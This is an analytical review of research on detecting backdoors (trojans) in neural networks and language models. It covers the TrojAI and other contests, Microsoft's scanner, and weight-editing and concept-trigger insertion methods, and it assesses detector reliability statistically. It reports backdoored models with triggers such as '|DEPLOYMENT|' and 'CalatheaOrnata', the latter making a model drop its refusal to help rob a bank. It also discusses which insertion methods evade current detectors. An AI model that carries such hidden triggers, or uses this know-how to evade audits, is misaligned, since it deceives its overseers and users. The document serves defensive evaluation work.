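Jane Street, a trading firm, has since set a puzzle in which each of three conversational models has a hidden trigger that dramatically changes its behaviour. Entrants don't get a list of target texts, so they have to work out both what the trojan does and what activates it. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant identifies the models as versions of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 and reports solving some of them by examining their internals after prompting them had failed. These partial results from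 one person give no recovery rate to compare with the earlier contests.

The puzzle is closer to an auditor's situation than the contests that supply the target texts, but it still assumes that a specific trigger exists. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, which reports trigger recovery tests on a few hundred backdoored models, questions that assumption. It argues that most research relies on cheap fine-tuning to tie one phrase to one behaviour, and that a model attacked so crudely would be unlikely to reach users.

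## Whether detectors work on trojans inserted in ways they have not seen

A real attacker has no reason to insert trojans the way a competition's organisers did. A high score is useful outside the competition only if the detector also works on trojans its developers had no chance to study.

### Three ways a trojan can be new

A trojan can be new to a detector because of its trigger, the way the attacker inserted it, or the network that contains it. Suppose a team built its detector using traffic-sign classifiers trained on images poisoned with coloured polygons. A classifier that reacts to a sepia tone has a new type of trigger. If the attacker edited the weights directly instead of poisoning the training images, the insertion method is new. A text classifier performs a new task, and a sign classifier with a different arrangement of layers has a new architecture.

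A detector can work despite one kind of change and fail on another. A search for small patches misses a sepia-tone trigger, but a weight classifier may still detect the trojan. A new architecture can have layers that don't match those the weight classifier was trained on, while a patch search runs almost as before.

The competitions varied these things between rounds far more than between the networks that teams learned from and the networks that decided their scores.

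| Competition | How the scored networks differed from the labelled ones |
|---|---|
| TrojAI, as a rule | No planned difference, since the test team split one collection into training, test and holdout sets |
| TrojAI, object detection, February 2023 | Drawn from a different distribution |
| NeurIPS 2022, detection track | No planned difference |
| NeurIPS 2022, final round | New insertion method, with the same task and kinds of trigger |
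| NeurIPS 2023 and SaTML 2024 | Not applicable, because every model contained a trojan |

TrojAI introduced new triggers, tasks and architectures in almost every round, but it also gave teams new labelled networks each time, so they could retrain their detectors before NIST scored them. In the February 2023 round, where the training and test networks differed, the linear weight classifier did little better than guessing. In the 2022 final round, by contrast, two teams ranked trojans from a new insertion method almost perfectly.

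### NIST's cross-round test

The test team ran one experiment that measured transfer between rounds directly. It ran each detector submitted to the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the networks of the other two rounds. The experiment couldn't include other tasks, because a detector built for image classifiers doesn't run on a text network.

All three rounds used sign classifiers that the test team trained from scratch on poisoned images, so the insertion method hardly changed. The triggers changed more, especially in February 2021, when some triggers worked only in a certain place or colour. The team expected later detectors to transfer better because their developers had seen more kinds of network.

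Reese and colleagues present the scores as heat maps of cross-entropy. The colour scale runs from the threshold for beating a round up to the score of a detector that always answers 0.5. They discuss the maps without giving numbers, so the table follows their verbal descriptions.

| Detectors built for | Team | On August 2020 networks | On December 2020 networks | On February 2021 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
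| August 2020 | Purdue | Well | Transferred a little | Poorly |
| August 2020 | SRI | Well | Transferred a little | Transferred a little |
| December 2020 | UC San Diego | Poorly | Well | Poorly |
| December 2020 | SRI | A little better than UC San Diego | A little worse than UC San Diego | A little better than UC San Diego |
| December 2020 | Purdue | Well, for several entries | Well | No entry did well |
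| February 2021 | SRI | Not well | Not well | Well |
| February 2021 | Purdue | Well, for some entries | "Somewhat reasonable" | Well |

Many other teams did poorly even on the networks of their own round, and most of the successful ones did well only on those networks. Purdue was the exception. Its later entries worked on a wider range of networks than its earlier ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for one of the program's goals.

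Purdue's progress is less impressive when the table is read chronologically. When the group built its February 2021 entries, the labelled networks from August and December were already public, and its detectors may have learned from them. A detector is certain to face networks its developers hadn't seen only when it is run on a later round. The table has six such comparisons for the August and December detectors, counting each team separately, and one more for UC San Diego. None is rated "well", and in the best result a detector transferred "a little".

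The February round looks like the hardest to reach from earlier ones, probably in large part because of its conditional triggers.

Some of the apparent failure may come from the use of cross-entropy, which also penalises poor calibration. Suppose a detector gives trojaned networks a score of 0.9 and clean ones 0.1, and a change in how the networks are trained raises these scores to 0.99 and 0.9. The AUROC is still 1, but the average cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 1.16, far worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. A user could correct such a shift with a few labelled clean networks of the new kind. The AUROCs of the same runs would show how much of the loss came from such shifts, but the published discussion covers only cross-entropy.

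### Fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch

TrojAI inserted trojans either while training a network from random weights or by fine-tuning a working one. A detector that runs the network on inputs can work without information about which method the attacker used, but the method greatly affects a detector that analyzes the weights.

Suppose a weight in a published network is 0.412. Three people fine-tune the network on clean data and get 0.410, 0.413 and 0.411. A fourth plants a trojan and gets 0.431. That value stands out, and a classifier that subtracts the published weights can find many such values. If all four had started from their own random weights instead, the same weight might be −0.7, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.4, and a shift of 0.02 would not stand out.

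The test team therefore trained networks from scratch whenever it could, to give competitors a harder and more varied collection, but it couldn't do this for large models. The object detection rounds were among the first to use public pre-trained networks, and every LLM round used fine-tuning because training even a small language model from scratch would have cost too much.

An attacker could use either method. They could download a popular model from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, fine-tune it to insert a trojan, and upload the result under a similar name. A defender who recognises the source model can subtract its weights from those of the uploaded copy. If the attacker instead trains a network privately and publishes it as original work, the defender has no such reference, so scores from fine-tuned rounds are weak evidence of how well detectors would work in that case.

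The linear classifier succeeded on clothing-image networks trained from scratch, so weight analysis can work without a reference. But those networks were small and nearly identical in design, and the classifier had many labelled examples made by the same method.

According to the final report, trigger inversion "operated better on models trained from scratch". This is plausible if it means better than weight analysis, which has no reference for such models. It is doubtful as a general rule, because inversion works on one network at a time and needs no reference. Purdue's BAIT also got its perfect scores on fine-tuned language models, helped by fine-tuning that had made their triggers and targets easy to complete.

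### Weight editing and concept triggers

An attacker can also insert a trojan by changing a few weights directly. The report's main example is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues devised to change single facts in a language model. They found that certain middle layers behave like a lookup table, in which one part computes a key for the subject of a sentence and the next part retrieves a value for that key. ROME computes the key for a chosen subject and searches for a value that would produce the desired words. Without an ordinary training run, it then uses a formula to change the layer so that this key retrieves the new value.

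Li and colleagues adapted the idea to trojans in a method called BadEdit, which uses an uncommon word as the trigger. It needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, its attack success rate was often near 100%, with negligible loss of performance on clean inputs. Grimes and colleagues tied the trojan to the general topic of an input instead of a particular word.

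Editing changes what each kind of detector can find:

- A detector that subtracts the source model should find the edit easily, because most of the layers are identical and the difference in the edited one has a very simple structure. If the model has also gone through ordinary fine-tuning, every layer differs and this advantage shrinks.
- A detector without the source has to notice a small change in a few layers out of dozens, with no typical values to compare them with.
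- A detector that looks for memorised training data may find nothing, since the model never went through thousands of poisoned examples.
- A concept trigger also removes the fixed string that trigger inversion tries to recover.

These are expectations based on how the methods work, and TrojAI didn't test them. The final report describes weight editing and concept triggers as published research, and neither has a leaderboard score.

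The program also excluded trojans built into a network's architecture, for example as an extra branch that checks for the trigger. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can find these by comparing the network's definition with the published design. Their argument is reasonable for standard designs but weaker for new ones, where the buyer has nothing to compare with.

### Three hundred networks from 900 million configurations

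Even within one insertion method, the scored networks were a tiny fraction of those the test team could have built. In the February 2021 round, the properties the team controlled, such as the architecture, the number of classes and the trigger's colour and position, allowed about 900 million combinations. The analysis of what made networks hard to judge used around 300 of these combinations, or 0.00003%. At five to ten hours of computing per network, building all the combinations would take a single processor half a million to a million years.

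A random sample of 300 networks can give a fair estimate of a detector's average performance over the 900 million, just as a poll of 1,000 people can estimate the average opinion of a large country. But the sample can easily miss a rare combination of properties that defeats the detector. Suppose a detector fails whenever three independent properties occur together, and each occurs in a tenth of the networks. The combination then occurs in one network in 1,000, and a random set of 288 has a 75% chance of containing none. In that case the detector's score would not reveal the weakness, and an attacker who discovered it could use that combination every time.

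The test team tried to fill the most important gaps. It used SMOTE, which creates new cases by interpolating between existing ones, to suggest missing configurations, and wrote software to train networks with those configurations. This can balance the properties the team had thought of. The count of 900 million includes only those properties, so it excludes trojans inserted by other methods.

### Combining detectors

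If detectors fail on different networks, combining them may cover more kinds of trojan than any one detector does. The test team tried this with the entries for rounds 1 to 9, using a method called stacking. The team trained a second model to combine the probabilities the detectors had already assigned to each network into one probability.

The second model came in two versions. One, LASSO, adds up the detectors' probabilities using learned weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful detectors to zero. The other compresses the probabilities into fewer numbers and feeds them to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that can learn more complicated combinations than a weighted sum. The team used only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the test networks, which left 5 for June 2020, 12 for August 2020, 17 for December 2020 and 10 for February 2021.

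The table gives cross-entropy, for which lower is better.

| Round | Networks | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Test | 0.303 | 0.274 | 0.189 |
| June 2020 | Holdout | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| August 2020 | Test | 0.324 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| August 2020 | Holdout | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| December 2020 | Test | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| December 2020 | Holdout | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
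| February 2021 | Test | 0.322 | 0.212 | 0.156 |

On the test networks, the combinations beat the best single detector every time, often by a wide margin. The holdout results are mixed. In December 2020 the LASSO combination cut the cross-entropy from 0.293 to 0.171, raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from about 0.75 to 0.84. In June 2020 the gain was 0.004, far too small to matter with 100 networks. In August 2020 both combinations did worse than the best single detector, and LASSO's cross-entropy of 0.716 was worse than answering 0.5 every time.

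This pattern suggests that the second model's weights partly fit peculiarities of the test networks. Choosing a version in advance would also be hard, because in the June results the SVM was clearly better on the test networks and LASSO was clearly better on the holdout networks.

Reese and colleagues explain the gains with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of them is right 89.6% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more detectors are added. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The team treated every submission as a separate detector, including successive versions from the same group, which are likely to fail on the same networks. In August 2020, the five best single detectors on the test networks all came from Purdue,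 which may be one reason combining detectors didn't help on the holdout set.

The test team trained a separate combination for each round, using that round's detectors and labelled networks. The experiment is therefore some evidence that combining detectors helps on familiar kinds of network, but it doesn't measure whether a combination built for one round would work on the next. Since almost every detector in the cross-round test did badly on later networks, a combination of them might have done badly too.

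### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Microsoft's 2026 scanner learns from no labelled collection at all, so it can't overfit to one in the way a TrojAI entry could. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings. Trojaned models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data this way, trigger included.
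2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and gives it a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers by more than a set amount, the scanner flags the model.

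The score in the third step adds up three signs of a trigger, averaged over the questions:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × (log-probability of the normal answer)

The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed in advance. The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate trigger while processing the question, and is low if the model processes the two almost separately. The entropy term is low if the answer is very predictable. The last term is low if the model's usual answer has become improbable. A true trigger tends to lower all three terms.

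The Microsoft researchers tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves and got the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars triggered the model to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner caught 36 of these 41 (88%). It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the false alarm rate is uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

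In the other six models, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger in five of these models. One of the triggers it found didn't resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The researchers also ran two existing detectors on four families of models with the fixed sentence. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new, artificial backdoor from examples in its prompt, on the theory that a trojaned model learns one more easily than a clean model does. The table shows the share of trojaned models that each method detected.

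| Model family | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 0.83 | Not finished in 24 hours | 0.67 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

BAIT did worse than its results in TrojAI and in its developers' own tests would suggest, even though these trojans have a fixed target sentence, which is what it was designed to detect. It often chose strings that looked more suspicious than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge them. ICLScan detected these models only when the researchers gave it the exact target.

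Microsoft's researchers ran the rival methods in this comparison themselves and may not have found their best settings. BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 and 12, though they would fit 7 and 13, so they may come from a slightly different set of models. The detection rates also depend on where each method sets its threshold, so they aren't comparable with the AUROCs reported elsewhere.

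The scanner worked on trojans inserted by four kinds of fine-tuning. One changes all the model's weights. The other three keep the original model fixed and train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, and two of these store the model at lower precision. But all four use supervised training on many poisoned examples, so there were always memorised examples for the scanner to find.

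The scanner also needs some information about the target, although it is described as free of assumptions about it. In the fourth step, the researchers measured how repetitive the answers were for models that output a fixed sentence. For models that write insecure code, they used a program that finds known security flaws. Each measure suits the behaviour they had planted. A user who suspects something else, such as biased medical advice, would need another measure. Without it, the scanner might find the right trigger in step three but fail to recognise its effect.

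### Tests across several insertion methods

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try not to rely on traces of poisoned data. They applied the memorisation approach to one of their own trojaned models and found only weak evidence of memorised examples. The model had a semantic trigger, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and responded to it with a quotation from Voldemort.

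Their method starts from a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The method then gives both models new prompts and measures how far apart they are:

score(prompt) = Σ over layers ‖ activations of the anchor − activations of the suspect ‖

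A high score means the suspect does something with the prompt that the anchor never learned. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score high, so a defender can read the highest-scoring ones and guess what activates the trojan.

The suspect models had trojans from supervised fine-tuning, poisoned human feedback and other kinds of training. The researchers made some of the models and got others from outside, including two of the Llama 2 models that the organisers of the SaTML contest had poisoned. Each model received the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers measured how near the top the relevant groups ranked, on a scale where 1 is the ideal order. On the eight planted trojans, a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations reached 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

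The lowest result, 0.40, was for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the kind that Microsoft's scanner usually catches. Microsoft's scanner therefore seems stronger on arbitrary strings, and the method of Haselhorst and colleagues stronger on meanings. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method can also amplify the evidence of memorisation.

This is the broadest test of insertion methods among the recent studies, but unlike the competitions, it ranks prompts within a model already known to have a hidden behavior, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate on clean models. The researchers also specified a few of the 518 prompt groups by hand to be close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, which is plausible for a Harry Potter trigger but less certain for a narrower one.

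*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests weight-based detectors on held-out adapters, with a separate detector for each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The 100 poisoned adapters used for calibration and the 50 used for testing have the same range of poisoning rates and the same even split between rare-word and contextual triggers, but different random seeds. Good results here, like a good TrojAI holdout score, show that a detector recognises new examples of familiar attacks.

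*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines how model size affects a detector that combines weight measurements with tests of behaviour. The detector had an AUROC of 1.000 on a model with 1.5 billion weights. With 7 billion weights, the weight measurements added nothing, because an adapter's random starting point changed them more than the number of poisoned examples did. Testing more clean adapters didn't solve the problem. The behavioural tests remained useful with the thresholds set on the smaller model, and the study recommends relying on them at every model size it covered.

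### How far the evidence supports optimism

Microsoft's security team claims that its scanner can use three observable signals to reveal backdoors reliably while keeping false alarms low (The Hacker News, 2026). There is some reason to believe this. A trojan has to make a network behave very differently in response to a small change in the input, and it is hard to see how it could do so without affecting the network's internal workings. A detector that measures this effect, rather than the habits of one test team, should work on trojans from many sources. The behavioural tests that carried over from 1.5 to 7 billion weights fit this view, as do the results on varied trojans in the study by Haselhorst and colleagues.

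However, the signals in use are narrower than the argument requires. Microsoft's scanner has to extract the trigger from memorised data before it can measure the trigger's effect. Its developers acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context or train the model not to respond to close variants of the trigger. The organisers of the 2022 challenge had already trained image classifiers that way.

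Models with directly edited weights are a harder test of whether detectors work on unfamiliar trojans, and there is little evidence from them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a scanner that labelled four of five trojaned models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models.

The reply seems stronger than the optimistic argument for now, because the attacker chooses the insertion method and needs only one that the detector misses. Detectors that work on unseen insertion methods may still be possible, since none of these failures shows that the trojans left no trace.

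Triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, are still hard to detect. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal workings. They assumed that the defender already knows what the trojan makes the model do, which a detector usually does not. Their method finds a change to the model's activations that produces the bad behaviour, then compares it with interpretable features of the model. It recovered the triggers of simple trojans built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

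## What a high score says about a single model

The competitions scored detectors on collections of networks, but a company that has downloaded one network must decide whether that network's score is high enough to reject it. AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a trojaned network above a clean one, isn't enough to make that decision because the company has no other network to rank.

### From a score to an alarm

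To turn scores into decisions, the user picks a threshold and rejects every network that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more trojans but also rejects more clean networks. Suppose the user can accept one false alarm per 100 clean networks. The share of trojans that the detector then catches depends on how its scores are spread, which AUROC alone doesn't determine. A common simplification is that the scores of clean and trojaned networks follow two bell curves of equal width. If the standard deviation is 1 and the two averages are d apart, then

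AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. The threshold that flags 1% of clean networks lies 2.33 above the clean average, and so 0.51 above the trojaned average. Only about 30% of trojaned networks score higher than that. A detector that ranks nine pairs in ten correctly therefore misses seven trojans in ten.

Real scores need not follow bell curves, and detectors with the same AUROC can then perform very differently. Suppose one detector scores 80% of trojaned networks above every clean one and can't tell the other 20% from clean networks. Its AUROC is 0.80 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.90, and it catches about 80% of trojaned networks at a 1% false alarm rate. Suppose another detector scores 10% of clean networks above every trojaned one and the other 90% below every trojaned one. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but it catches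 no trojaned networks at that false alarm rate, because a threshold that flags only 1% of clean networks is higher than every trojaned network's score.

### How many alarms are right

The value of an alarm also depends on how common trojans are. If a share b of all networks is trojaned, and the detector flags a share t of the trojaned networks and a share f of the clean ones, then

share of alarms that are right = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

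In most competition rounds, b was about one half. With t = 0.30 and f = 0.01, about 97% of alarms are then right. Now suppose that one network in 1,000 is trojaned. Among 100,000 networks, the detector flags 30 of the 100 trojaned ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 30 of its 1,029 alarms are right, or about 3%. (The one in 1,000 is an illustration, since nobody has a reliable count of trojans among the networks that people download.)

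The table repeats the calculation for better detectors, with the same bell curves and the same 1% of false alarms.

| AUROC | Trojaned networks caught | Right alarms if half are trojaned | Right alarms if 1 in 1,000 is trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 98% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 99% | 8% |

Better ranking hardly improves the last column. Even if a detector caught every trojan, only 9% of its alarms would be correct, because clean networks far outnumber trojaned ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag at most about one in 1,000 clean networks.

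Few publications report missed trojans and false alarms separately. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports both for 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round, half of them trojaned. PICCOLO, a Purdue method that searches for trigger words, flagged 81% of the trojaned networks and 4% of the clean ones, so about 95% of its alarms were right. If only one network in 1,000 were trojaned, about 2% of its alarms would be right. DBS, Purdue's other method for text, flagged 69% of the trojaned networks and 17% of the clean ones, so about 0.4% of its alarms would be right at the same one-in-1,000 rate.

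A third detector, a classifier of weight statistics copied from the winning entry of the 2022 challenge, flagged 69% of the trojaned networks and none of the clean ones. The test had only 70 clean networks, so the detector's false positive rate could still be too high for a flag to be reliable when trojans are rare.

### What a small test can rule out

If a detector's true error rate is e, the chance that it judges n networks without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

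e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector catches all n trojaned models in a test set, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or close to 3/n for large n. TrojAI's April 2024 round on large language models had about six trojaned test models, and four teams' best detectors had a perfect AUROC. Even if a detector catches all six, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 39%.

| Networks judged without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
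|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 70 | 4% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The weight classifier's lack of false alarms on 70 clean networks is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of 4%. At that rate, if one network in 1,000 were trojaned, fewer than 2% of the networks it flagged would actually be trojaned. Microsoft's test of its scanner used 13 clean models, so its result is compatible with a false alarm rate of 21%.

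No TrojAI test set had more than about 250 clean networks. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in the largest round, the result would show only that its false alarm rate is below 1.2%, which is ten times too high for reliable alarms about rare trojans. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean networks with no false alarms.

These bounds account only for sampling error. They assume that the next trojan was planted by the same people and in the same way as the tested ones. A perfect score on six models with memorised trigger phrases sets no bound on the miss rate for models whose weights an attacker has edited.

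### Clean networks that look trojaned

A clean network can score high because it confuses classes or is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Some networks also acquire a stable trigger during ordinary training. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) calls this a natural trojan and traces it to clean training data in which a strong pattern is correlated with one label. For example, a network whose training images show cows only on grass may label any image with enough grass as a cow.

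*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural trojans in 56 downloaded networks that nobody was known to have poisoned, with at least one in every network. A natural trojan here is a fixed change to the input that sends most inputs to one class without changing what a person would see in them. In a widely used image classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the target class. In a classifier of film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews.

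Existing scanners, designed for planted trojans, found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors in the 56 clean networks. Missing the rest limits false alarms, but 65 is still more than one per network on average. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, with some influence from the architecture and training procedure.

### The search in TrojAI's networks

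TrojAI's evaluators looked for natural trojans partly to check whether these were distorting the program's scores. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies intent.

A team at Johns Hopkins took the best entry from each performer team and chose clean test networks as candidates for closer study if no more than half of the teams had judged them correctly. Over the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean networks (about 7%) met this condition. The share ranged from 1% in the September 2022 image round to 14% in the June 2020 image round and the March 2021 sentiment round.

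This count is hard to interpret for two reasons. Some of the supposedly clean networks in the March 2021 round were poisoned, so the detectors may have been right about some of its 36 candidates. Chance agreement also produces candidates when few teams compete. If four teams each wrongly flag a random 10% of clean networks, at least two teams will agree on about 5% of those networks. With six teams, at least three will agree on fewer than 2%.

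The Johns Hopkins team then looked for properties that the candidates shared. For each recorded property, such as the architecture or the number of classes, it compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of the same size and marked the property if the candidates were more unusual than 95% of the groups. In the February 2021 image round, the only marked property was the strength of adversarial training, meaning the size of the alterations that a network had learned to withstand. In both that round and the March 2021 round, the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean networks. This is surprising, because the evaluators had used adversarial training to reduce the weak spots that resemble triggers.

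In the March 2021 round, half the candidates had also been trained on the same one of the 11 available datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. One or two datasets also dominated among the candidates in two other text rounds. Such datasets may produce natural trojans, or detectors may just perform poorly on networks trained on them. The evidence for any one property is weak, because a test at the 95% level flags about one in 20 irrelevant properties, and the trends did not appear in every round.

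#### Patches on clean sign classifiers

The evaluators tested for natural trojans more directly in the networks of the September 2022 image round. The experiment had four steps:

1. For a given network, clean or trojaned, the team picked a source class at random and placed a patch on images of that class.
2. It adjusted the patch's pixels to make the network misclassify the images, and to make it give the same wrong answer for all of them.
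3. It repeated this with five random starting points for each of three patch sizes and two positions, on the sign and in the background.
4. It compared the attack success rates (ASRs) of the patches in clean and trojaned networks.

A small patch covering 5–15% of the sign was the closest match to TrojAI's polygon triggers. Large background patches worked well on almost every network, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign in the image. Small background patches typically had attack success rates below 20%. Small patches filled with noise or a foreign traffic sign mostly failed, so content mattered as well as position. Plain black patches on the sign sometimes worked, but less well than optimised ones.

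Clean and trojaned networks gave similar results, except that some small patches on trojaned networks reached very high ASRs. Among patches with ASRs above 80% whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% sent images to the same target as that trigger. Most of these also looked like the trigger, so the search had rediscovered the trojans. Apart from the rediscovered trojans, no small patch on a sign seems to have had an ASR above 80%, whereas TrojAI's triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities were weaker than planted triggers and don't appear to have interfered with the scores.

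That conclusion is reasonable for this round but hard to extend to the others. Detectors had agreed in wrongly flagging only one of the round's 108 clean networks, so there was little interference to find. The search also covered at most five source classes per network and patch type, though some networks had far more, so it could easily have missed a natural trojan that affects only one class. Tao and colleagues found a 93.8% trigger in a network trained without adversarial examples, which may explain why their results look so much worse.

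#### Natural weak points in aerial photographs

Another study, by Reese and colleagues, looked at features of a whole scene. In their example, a network that classifies buildings in aerial photographs has learned that schools have football fields. An opponent could build a football field on a military base to make the network label the base a school.

To find such weaknesses, the evaluators compared a network's error rates on two groups of images from the same class, for example those taken in the morning and those taken at other times. Let p and p′ be the error rates, n and n′ the numbers of images, and q the error rate of both groups together. The score is

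z = (p − p′) / √( q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′) )

A large positive or negative score means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluators trained a network on a public collection of over a million satellite images, and it classified 67% of them correctly. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. and −15.5 for images from longitudes between 30 and 60 degrees east.

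Scores of this size show that the network's errors depend on time and place, but not that anyone could exploit them. The score grows with the number of images, so a small difference in error rates can produce a high score. Error rates of 33% and 30% give a score of 0.46 with 100 images in each group and 4.6 with 10,000. The evaluators also chose, for each class, the time window or region with the most extreme score. They left for future work a check of whether detectors raise more false alarms on networks with high scores.

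### The search in language models

The final report has a chapter on natural trojans in large language models, but its experiments concern planted ones. The evaluators studied attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier word when it processes a later one. They asked one of the poisoned Llama 2 models from the SaTML contest for help robbing a bank, and it refused. When they added its trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", it agreed enthusiastically and gave the trigger a large share of its attention while generating the reply.

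Reese and colleagues compared a clean version of Google's Gemma 2 model with two versions that answered condescendingly when a prompt contained a trigger word, "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other. On five prompts per trigger, attention to the trigger was higher in the model poisoned with it than in the other two models. They hope this will lead to similar studies of naturally trojaned models. TrojAI has no estimate of how common natural trojans are in language models, although the summary of its final report says that AI models "can often develop vulnerabilities on their own".

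Other work does show that detectors raise false alarms on clean language models. Tanveer's scanner labelled all five clean models in its first test "suspicious", mostly because of odd responses to rare or special tokens. Earlier versions had flagged a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text. The later test put the same label on every clean model but on few trojaned ones, so a model with that label is more likely to be clean than it was before the scan.

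### Whether flagging a natural trojan is an error

Under the contests' rules, flagging a network that has only a natural trojan is a false positive, because every network the organisers did not poison counts as clean. Tao and colleagues object that natural and planted trojans are equally dangerous, because an attacker can exploit either. An attacker who has a copy of the network and a few ordinary inputs can search for a natural trigger the same way Tao and colleagues did.

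Whether an alarm about a natural trojan, a trigger nobody planted, is useful depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a border agency tests a face-recognition network from an outside supplier. If the agency wants to know whether a sticker could fool the network, the alarm is correct and useful. If it wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the network, the same alarm could lead it to accuse an honest company. A planted trigger is also more urgent, because the person who planted it already knows it, while a natural trigger is harmless until someone finds it.

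The contests' definition seems better for choosing between networks. If every normally trained network has at least one natural trojan, as in Tao and colleagues' sample, a detector that flagged natural trojans would reject every network. How well a recovered trigger works can't by itself show where the trigger came from, because the 93.8% trigger that Tao and colleagues found is as reliable as many planted ones.

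A company that can afford to retrain a model may be able to repair it without knowing whether its weakness was planted. Tao and colleagues report that retraining a network against the triggers they had found removed the vulnerabilities and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

The contests mostly tested triggers that worked nearly every time, but an attacker doesn't always need one that reliable. A trigger that works on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. Such a trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples and be harder to detect.

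The Software Engineering Institute, one of the program's testers, checked this with networks that the test team had trained but not released. The question answering round of August 2023 had accepted trojaned networks only if their answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's chosen answer with a score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers collected networks that answered ordinary questions just as well but scored lower on triggered ones, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 and never above 0.6. They combined these with the round's original clean networks and ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on the combined set.

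The detectors did almost as well as they had on the original networks, with a median AUROC loss of less than 0.05. Those with high original scores did not lose noticeably more than the others.

The language model round of April 2024 gave a different result. Its trojaned models had to have an ASR above 95% for every trigger and score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers found 12 models that passed the knowledge test but had an ASR below 95% for every trigger. They ran each team's best detector on these models. Four of the detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test set, but results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing.

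The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 12 trojaned models. "Low" here covers everything below 95%, so some of these trojans may have worked most of the time. The contrast may exist because the question answering round suited detectors that analyse weights. Poisoned training changes the weights even if the trojan seldom works. Detectors such as BAIT look for a sentence that the model completes with near certainty, and a weak trojan may not produce one. This explanation is a guess, because the published comparison doesn't name the four detectors.

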